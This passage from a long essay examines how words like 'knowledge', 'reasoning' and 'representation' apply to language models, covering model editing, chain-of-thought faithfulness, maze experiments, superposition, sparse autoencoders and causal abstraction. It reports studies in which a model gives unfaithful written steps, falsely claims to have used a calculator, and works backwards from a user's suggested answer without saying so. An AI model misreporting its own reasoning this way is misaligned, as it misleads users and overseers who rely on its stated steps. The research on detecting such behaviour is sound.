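Niu and colleagues would rather drop the word "knowledge". They complain of "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning" and argue that what ROME changes has none of the features philosophers associate with knowledge. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They want researchers to separate a system's observed performance from claims about the capacities behind it, and to describe each capacity individually.

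The two sides could agree on the results of every experiment in this section. If a model can name Daphne Barrington's film but not the film's director, Yildirim and Paul would say that its knowledge is tied to one kind of task, while Niu and colleagues would say that "knowledge" was the wrong word from the start. A person who has just read that Barrington directed the film can say who directed it, so the model's gap is much larger than similar gaps in human knowledge, such as the difficulty of reciting the alphabet backwards.

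The word "knowledge" has another problem, which calling it "instrumental" doesn't solve. People can only know what is true, but ROME can edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris as easily as it could edit it back to Seattle. Meng and colleagues' term, "factual association", avoids this problem and also suggests that the link may run in only one direction.

The word "stores" is easier to defend. A model can name the Space Needle's city when the prompt doesn't give it, so training must have left the necessary information in the weights, and tracing shows that the middle feed-forward layers help to recall it. If a model stores a fact, we can reasonably expect it to answer a direct question about the fact and most paraphrases of that question. Its ability to answer the reversed question or combine the fact with another depends on how it was trained and has to be tested separately.

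## Chain of thought: when written steps are called reasoning

Language models often do better on questions that combine several facts or calculations if they write out the steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) called these written steps a "chain of thought" and showed a simple way to make a model produce them.

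Wei and colleagues begin their prompt with eight solved problems. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt would give only the question and the answer, 11. Theirs also shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then receives a new question, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 after an ordinary prompt. After the prompt with steps, the same model, with unchanged weights, writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

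On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. It helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they wrote none.

The paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning", but near the end Wei and colleagues write that its success "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'". In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) cite this contrast as an example of strategic polysemy, the use of a word that readers understand in its technical and everyday senses at once.

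Someone who says that a language model reasons may mean that it solves problems people can solve only by reasoning, that the steps it writes produce its answer, or that the computation inside the network passes through intermediate conclusions, whether or not the model writes anything down. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Solving problems that need reasoning

By late 2026, there was little doubt that AI systems could solve such problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day,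 Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was one of many such results. In December 2026, the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

Solving an open problem is better evidence of reasoning than a high benchmark score. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, warn that a model can score well on a reasoning test because the questions, or thousands of similar ones, were in its training data. A model can't have copied a proof that nobody had found. Checking the proof in Lean also rules out a fluent argument with a hidden gap, which one would expect from a system that only imitated the style of proofs.

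Millière and Buckner point out that models that solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of simple trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The successes still count, but these failures show that the ability is uneven. They are a good reason not to assume that a model will get an easy question right because it produced a difficult proof.

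The proof is also a very long series of valid written steps, but it doesn't record how Claude and Alpöge found it. A shorter version, at 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks had confirmed it too. Since the same proof can be written at such different lengths, readers can learn little from its text about the search that led to it.

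### Do the written steps produce the answer?

In theory, writing steps could help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Once it has written "3" in the apple problem, that number is part of its input, and the next calculation can start from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite a result by Merrill and Sabharwal about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine can do a computation in t(n) steps on an input of length n, an idealised transformer can simulate it by writing t(n) tokens. This establishes that a transformer can use written steps to compute, but experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

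Wei and colleagues tried two other kinds of prompt. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, with one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting, so the improvement came neither from extra tokens alone nor from reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The researchers also read the steps that LaMDA, another Google model, wrote for 50 correct answers. The steps were valid in 48 cases, and in the other two the model had reached the right answer by coincidence.

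A more direct test is to change the steps during a run. If someone replaces "23 − 20 = 3" with "23 − 20 = 4", a model that depends on this step should answer 10. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on, and *valid* if its steps are correct and consistent with each other. They report that Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness in 2023 by paraphrasing steps, cutting them short and inserting errors, and that answers could stay the same despite substantial changes. When an answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

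Other researchers have added hints to questions, checked whether the model switched to the hinted answer, and then looked for any mention of the hint in its written steps. Turpin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a chain of thought can be a rationalisation, shaped by features of the prompt that it never mentions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues raised the same concern about newer models that write much longer chains.

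Zaman and Srivastava object that such tests require the steps to mention everything that influenced the answer. A hint could affect the steps, and the steps could then determine the answer, without the hint being mentioned. The tests therefore show that a chain of thought can leave out something important, but not that the model would have given the same answer without the steps.

### Steps from the wrong maze

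To check steps exactly, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a search algorithm called A\*, and a correct path. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each cell n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm takes the cell with the lowest score, crosses it off, adds its free neighbours to the list and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). A free cell at (1, 4) is one move from the start and at least two from the goal, so its score is 3, and the algorithm records it as "create 1 4 c1 c2". A program can check every such line for mistakes,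 such as a step into a wall, and can also check that the steps lead to the path the network finally gives.

For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the steps for a different maze.

| Mazes in training | Steps in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid steps among those | Correct paths, unfamiliar caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
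| Corridors without loops | none | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | from the right maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | from another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | from the right maze | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | from another maze | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on wrong steps never wrote valid steps, yet they usually found more correct paths than the networks trained on correct steps. Training on a mix of the two gave worse results. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the steps and recovered as the share of swapped steps approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more that the steps are consistent than that they are correct.

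The networks then received further training that rewarded only correct paths, similar to the method companies use for large models. The accuracy of the random-wall network that had learned from the right steps rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid steps among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor network, validity hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers doesn't always make the steps less valid, but it doesn't directly reward keeping them valid.

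Steps from another maze can't have taught a network how to search the maze in front of it, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps because more tokens allow more computation. The row of dots in the earlier experiment also allowed more computation, but Wei and colleagues' models hadn't been trained to use it. The swapped steps show that a network can do without valid steps, but a network trained on the right steps may still use them. The corridor network's steps were valid for nearly all the familiar mazes it solved, and it may well have read the path off them. To find out, someone would have to alter a step during a run and see whether the path changed too.

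### The case against "thoughts"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop calling the written steps "thoughts" or "reasoning traces" and use neutral terms such as "intermediate tokens". Much of their evidence, including the maze experiments, comes from their own group. They also discuss R1, a DeepSeek model that writes long chains before answering. DeepSeek's report presented it as impressive that R1 had written "aha" in the middle of a solution, as if it had suddenly realised something. But training had rewarded R1 for correct final answers regardless of what was in the steps, and people write "aha" often enough for a model to learn to write it from their text.

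R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek's R1, mixed English and Chinese in its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues report that accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained the model to write readable English. In one of their own studies, R1's long, meandering steps were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable. In another, seeing the steps or a summary of them made participants more likely to accept wrong answers that they couldn't check themselves.

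They propose, as a speculation, that the steps are additions to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, an addition PA is useful if

P(the model solves T, given T and PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This condition doesn't require PA to make sense to a person. In the apple problem, "23 − 20 = 3" would satisfy it, but so would a string of nonsense that made 9 more likely.

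Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests, about what users can learn from reading the steps. They do not object to research on how the steps help the model, and they exclude instructions that a model sends to other programs, because those must mean something outside the model. They also accept that some steps may be interpretable, as long as nobody relies on their being so.

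Nwadike and colleagues share these doubts, but they treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and cite training methods that make a model's answers depend more on its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues would instead let developers optimise the steps for accuracy alone, even if the steps became vectors that correspond to no words. This could make models more capable, but nobody could then look for mistakes by reading the steps. The maze results are a reason to test written steps before trusting them, but it is less clear that they justify giving up on making the steps trustworthy.

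### Texas replaced by California

A model may also reach intermediate conclusions without writing them down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for these in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second network that approximately reproduces the model's activations from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they then traced how the features influenced one another and the answer. The traces describe the second network, so they tested the results by intervening on the original model.

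One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

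This is the same kind of evidence that came from changing a disc in Othello-GPT. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it inside the model changes the answer in the way expected of a two-step calculation. The model used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

In another example, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended it with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line, and changing them there changed the final word. This result weakens one of Kambhampati and colleagues' arguments about "aha", that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change and that each new token merely makes its input one token longer. Attention lets the model use activations from earlier tokens, and these can contain a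 plan. The word "aha" alone doesn't establish whether anything of this kind has changed, so that has to be tested.

### An addition problem and a misleading account

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another worked like an entry in a lookup table, giving a final digit of 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The tracing found no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training data.

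The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The researchers also examined steps that the model wrote before answering. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it computed the root of 64, as it had written in its steps. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and apparently guessed the value.

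In a third case, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely, and a different suggestion led to a different step. The written calculation was consistent and gave no sign that the model had started from the 4. The case fits Zaman and Srivastava's objection well, because the hint influenced the answer through the written step but was never mentioned.

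Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why attention selects certain information, so they can't say why the model used the hint. The examples show that hidden intermediate steps exist in one model from 2024 but not how common they are. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

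### Reasoning as search

Whether written steps count as reasoning depends partly on the definition. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways to reach a right answer. *Memorisation* reproduces a sequence of tokens almost exactly. *Comprehension* relies on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. *Reasoning* is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in an answer. They trace this idea to John Locke, who wrote that the mind searches for intermediate ideas when it can't compare two ideas directly.

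More formally, the system goes through a series of states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

and stops as soon as a test H(x, sₖ) finds that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the time to stop must depend on the states so far. A\* fits this definition exactly. Its state is the list of cells it has found and crossed off, each step depends on their scores, and it stops when it reaches the goal.

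The definition can separate questions that look alike. One of Wei and colleagues' worked examples asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the answer is "populated areas". Nwadike and colleagues use the same question as an example of comprehension, because the association between "people" and "populated" is enough to answer it. This fits Wei and colleagues' results, in which written steps barely improved scores on the test that contains this question.

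It also predicts that harder problems should take more steps. On the kind of maze it was trained on, the corridor network's number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the A\* search. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that a network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long chains for an empty grid, where A\* would need hardly any steps. These networks seem to have matched the number of steps to the difficulty of the problem only on the kind of problem they were trained on.

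The Dallas question fits this definition less well. The model connects the question to the answer, Austin, through an intermediate concept, Texas, but it takes two steps within a fixed number of layers, and nothing indicates that it could have taken more if needed. By the formal definition, this probably isn't reasoning. Yet most people would say that someone who worked out the capital this way had reasoned, if only a little. The formal definition is useful for designing tests, as Nwadike and colleagues intend, but it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word.

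### Does reasoning require a world model?

Some researchers, including LeCun, hold that real reasoning requires a world model that lets a system simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Problems in mathematics and formal logic, and many puzzles, come with explicit rules, and solving them doesn't depend on experience of the physical world.

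Their reply is convincing if a world model means a learned simulator, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis requires no predictions about falling objects or traffic. It is less convincing for a state map, since every search needs a record of where it has got to. A\* would fail without its list of explored cells. But that record can be temporary, and the system can build it from the problem itself without having learned anything about the world. A state map also doesn't guarantee reasoning. The taxi network trained on random walks tracks which intersection it is at, but that doesn't show that it compares possible routes before moving.

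Reasoning about whether to carry an umbrella requires some idea of how weather behaves. What a system must represent depends on what it is reasoning about, so only some reasoning tasks require a world model.

### Does reasoning require explicit rules?

In symbolic AI, reasoning meant applying a written rule to written statements, as Shakey's theorem prover did. Some philosophers require more. According to Millière and Buckner, Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises as justifying the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they can't do this, however good their proofs are. Critics respond that this condition would also exclude unconscious reasoning and most reasoning by animals.

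Other accounts are based on the kind of computation. Nicholas Shea distinguishes procedures that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, while inferring q from p and "if p then q" does not. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add that the representations must be structured like sentences and that the rule applied to them must be logical. Buckner has defended a much lower threshold, under which an animal can reason by comparing situations using something like a mental map.

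Networks can learn procedures that don't depend on content, without anyone writing down a rule. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a transformer had to follow chains of assignments in short programs. For example, given a = 7, b = a and c = b, it had to find c. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but it later learned a mechanism that worked for any variable names and values. Interventions confirmed that it passed information along the chain.

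Claude's addition features are an intermediate case. The feature that adds a final 6 to a final 9 covers only those digits, like one line in a table, so it is not a general rule of addition. But Lindsey and colleagues found it active in very different texts, not only in sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced it with the feature for two final nines, the prediction changed to 1998.

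Large models sometimes apply such procedures inconsistently. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, which are arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Other parts of the model can override this mechanism when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion. A definition of reasoning that required the same rule to be applied every time would therefore exclude human reasoning too.

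## Assumptions carried over from symbolic AI

The robot Shakey used the statement inroom(o1 r2) to record that object 1 was in room 2. The statement had a known place in memory, and an experimenter could delete it without changing the others. The planner that used it was a separate program. All the software consulted the same list of statements, so the robot had a single record of where the object was. The programmers had chosen the categories "in" and "room".

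Training does not guarantee that a neural network stores a concept as a separate item, in a definite place, for other parts of the network to use. Someone who hears that a language model "has a representation of Paris" may still assume all three. Researchers have to test for each property experimentally, and the results differ.

### Thoughts with parts

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols that can combine. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a feature of thought they called systematicity. If thoughts are built like sentences, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts use the same three parts in a different order. In a network with one unit for each whole thought, the two thoughts would share no parts, so the network could easily have one without the other.

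Connectionists model the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network can explain systematicity only if it has structured symbols, and that it is then just one way of building a symbolic machine.

Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have structure without containing symbols side by side. Take one vector for each person and one for each role, multiply every number in a person's vector by every number in the role's vector (written ⊗), and add up the results:

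s = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved.

Swapping the two people gives a different vector made from the same ingredients. The representation of each person may be spread over all the numbers in s, yet a simple calculation can recover either one, and a network can process s without taking it apart. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a sum are not really there and so cannot cause anything. Researchers can test a version of this objection by changing one component of a sum and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

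The argument holds up better in its claim that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity. Some networks acquire it, such as the transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments for any variable names, but researchers have to check each network.

### Concepts as directions

The closest thing to a separate symbol in current research is a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if it has the form

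h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where each W is the direction for one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is active. They expect networks to favour this format because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, which can read such directions easily. The best-known example comes from static word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

That example is less typical than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong hypothesis has known counterexamples, and the weak one is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample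 wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and to state whether the model uses the direction or only forms it.

A network can learn two relations of the same general kind but store only one in a form that a linear function can capture. In two language models, a linear function could turn the activations for a country into those for its capital, but no such function worked for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. The difference seems to depend on how often the names occur together in the training text.

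### Three features in two dimensions

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 activations could hold only 4,096 features. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can hold more by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. Their networks squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector and then try to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

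ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants. For three equally important features and two activations, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Leaving out b and giving each direction a length of 1, the directions are

- W₁ = (1, 0)
- W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

| Active features | Activations h | Readings Wᵀh | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
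| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, since ReLU removes the negative readings it produces for the other two. Two active features are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none are. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that were active most of the time, the networks represented only the most important ones. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them.

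Features in superposition are only approximately separate. For example, adding W₁ to the activations raises the first reading by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each. The taxi network's overlapping records of intersections had the same weakness. Shakey's programmers could delete one statement without changing the others, which is impossible with features in superposition.

### What sparse autoencoders find

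If networks use superposition, looking at single neurons will often be confusing, because one neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(Ah + a), ĥ = Df + d.

Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

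The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one input. Each column of D is then a candidate for one of the network's own directions.

Some of these candidates are impressive. Lee and colleagues describe an early study that found a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small language model, and a later one that found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up the bridge feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. Researchers used features from a related method to replace Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

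There are also good reasons to doubt that these features are the network's real units. The penalty on activity can distort them. Chanin and colleagues described "feature absorption", in which a feature for words with a certain first letter fails to respond to some of those words, because a more specific feature already covers them and activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from different starting points on the same activations of Llama 3 8B in 2025, only about 30% of the features recurred. If the network had one true list of items, one would expect the method to keep finding it. And in the 2025 comparison with feed-forward memories, the transformer's own neurons were nearly as interpretable as the autoencoder features.

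The steering results show that a feature's direction affects the output, but many other directions would too, so the results don't establish that the network's computation divides at that point rather than somewhere else.

### Circles, spirals and onions

Some concepts span more than one direction. Examples include the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues explained and a similar circle for days of the week. Two linear readings together locate a month on the circle, but neither represents the month by itself. A straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which corresponds to no month. Getting from November to April means turning 150 degrees around the circle, and Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models may do such sums this way.

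Lee and colleagues list representations with stranger shapes. In three language models, the representations of numbers in two-digit addition problems lie on a spiral. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols form "onion" representations. A vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position, so no direction stands for "second in the sequence".

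Lee and colleagues count circles as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the same findings as linear features with several dimensions, and say that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that is realised non-linearly. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because a circle is curved but lies in a flat plane. Circles do little to undermine the idea of separate items. Shakey's entry for its bearing was also a quantity that wraps around, and nobody thought that made it less of an item. The onion is a harder case, because two items share one line.

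### Where an item is and what reads it

Model editing has cast doubt on the idea that facts have fixed locations in a network, since edits worked in almost every layer regardless of where tracing had found the fact. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) adds a formal reason for caution. A network and a simpler model can agree under every corresponding intervention without this determining where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers must also assign each one to its own block of the network, and they need separate evidence for that assignment.

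The claim that a representation has a location is easier to defend within a single layer and for a single token. Researchers could write a new intersection into the taxi network's activations at one layer and token, and the network's next move usually changed to match. But the location was a set of directions spread over many neurons, so switching off a few neurons would not cleanly delete one intersection.

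MYCIN's medical rules were separate from the engine that applied them, so researchers could remove the rules and keep the engine. A neural network's weights can't be divided this way, because the weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle also do the calculating. Activations are more like data, because earlier layers produce them, later layers respond to them, and researchers can replace them in between. Text in the prompt is even more like data, which may be why models inferred more from a new fact in the prompt than from the same fact edited into their weights. The separation between data and engine therefore fits what a model is currently processing better than what it learned in training.

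### Two networks that draw the same skull

Shakey's designers had a strong reason to keep its statements consistent, because a theorem prover can derive anything from a contradiction. Training imposes no comparable requirement that a network handle a regularity the same way everywhere. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks often don't. They call a representation *fractured* if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

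Their main example is a pair of small networks. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel draws a picture. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture but random starting weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

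In the bred network, the hidden units show patterns that are the same on the left and right, which appear early and persist through the layers. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork with no symmetry before the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole face. This network seems to have learned the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the bred skull's history, since its ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

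The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues divided up the activations in other ways and when they changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the trained network is just as orderly when its activations are rotated. A better objection is that training on one picture doesn't require a network to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues agree that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network, and leave this to future work.

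Their evidence from large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such errors could come from separate mechanisms or from a single mechanism that works less reliably on unusual inputs. Othello-GPT's local rules are better evidence because researchers examined the mechanism itself.

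A fractured representation need not contain contradictions. The two halves of the trained network's skull image match until someone changes a weight. Contradictions can arise when an edit alters one mechanism but not its duplicate, which may be why the edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome did not carry over to related prompts.

### Human categories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the last assumption explicit. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that research on the inner mechanisms of networks can succeed only if this conjecture is true, which gives a reason to hope that it is true but isn't evidence for it. Their view of learning offers some support, because it holds that a network generalises by picking up regularities in its data, which come from a world that people also describe.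 But they acknowledge that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans.

People can learn to understand a category that they would not have chosen. The distinction between "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT surprised researchers but is easy to understand in hindsight. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of "feature" that allows for such categories. They roughly define a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

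The methods still favour familiar categories, because a probe can find only what someone has labelled. Shared labels can also mislead. Lee and colleagues note that one study of "gender" looked at turning "king" into "queen", while another looked at biased sentences about nurses, so a direction found in one might have little to do with a direction found in the other.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

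Researchers can claim more exactly that a network contains symbol-like structure by saying that it implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is the theory of what must be true of a network for it to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language that should keep researchers from telling "just-so stories" about networks.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm is

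B₁ = (A₁ is the same as A₂), B₂ = (A₃ is the same as A₄), C = (B₁ equals B₂).

Suppose the input is red, red, blue, green. Then B₁ is true, B₂ is false and the answer C is "no". Now take the value of B₁ from a run on a different input that began with red, blue. B₁ becomes false, both variables agree, and the answer changes to "yes". If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activations must correspond to B₁, and copying that part from the second run into the first must also change the network's answer to "yes". In general,

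τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same values for the algorithm's variables as running the algorithm under the matching intervention.

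In a network built by hand, two neurons could compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only if the first two inputs are the same, so together the neurons correspond to B₁. Trained networks rarely have neurons that match a variable this neatly. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map φ, a reversible function that transforms the activations before the swap. They apply φ to the activations from both runs, replace the coordinates assigned to B₁ in one run with those from the other, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

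### Any network, any algorithm

The significance of the result depends on which maps are allowed as φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The proof requires only mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

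This is because, if activations are distinct for every input, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input, look up what the algorithm would do after the swap, and produce activations that lead to that answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In one of their tasks, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". Using a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the task with two pairs, the match to a random network was over 80% accurate.

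The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm in the experiments, which copies the first object, never got much above 50% with any map. Training found maps for the other algorithms without much trouble, so Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that such artificial maps are hard to find fits only the copying algorithm.

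### Restrictions that restore content

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and often only rotations, because the next layer begins with a linear operation and so could use such a variable directly. With linear maps, the match in the mango task came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved as the model's accuracy did. A random network no longer passes, so passing is evidence of what the network has learned.

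Linear maps are still too permissive, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown. They imagine a model that records the gender of a sentence's subject in one neuron, g, which affects nothing. Another direction, n, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. With invented numbers, let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be −1 for both, so that the model correctly continues with "is". Now describe the activations by two new coordinates,

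p = g + n and q = g.

This is a reversible linear map. For the man, p is −2 and q is −1; for the woman, p is 0. If we copy the woman's p into the man's sentence and convert back, we get n = p − q = 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model writes "are". Although g has no effect on anything, the result makes it look as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural, because the map has connected a direction that only carries information to another that only controls the output.

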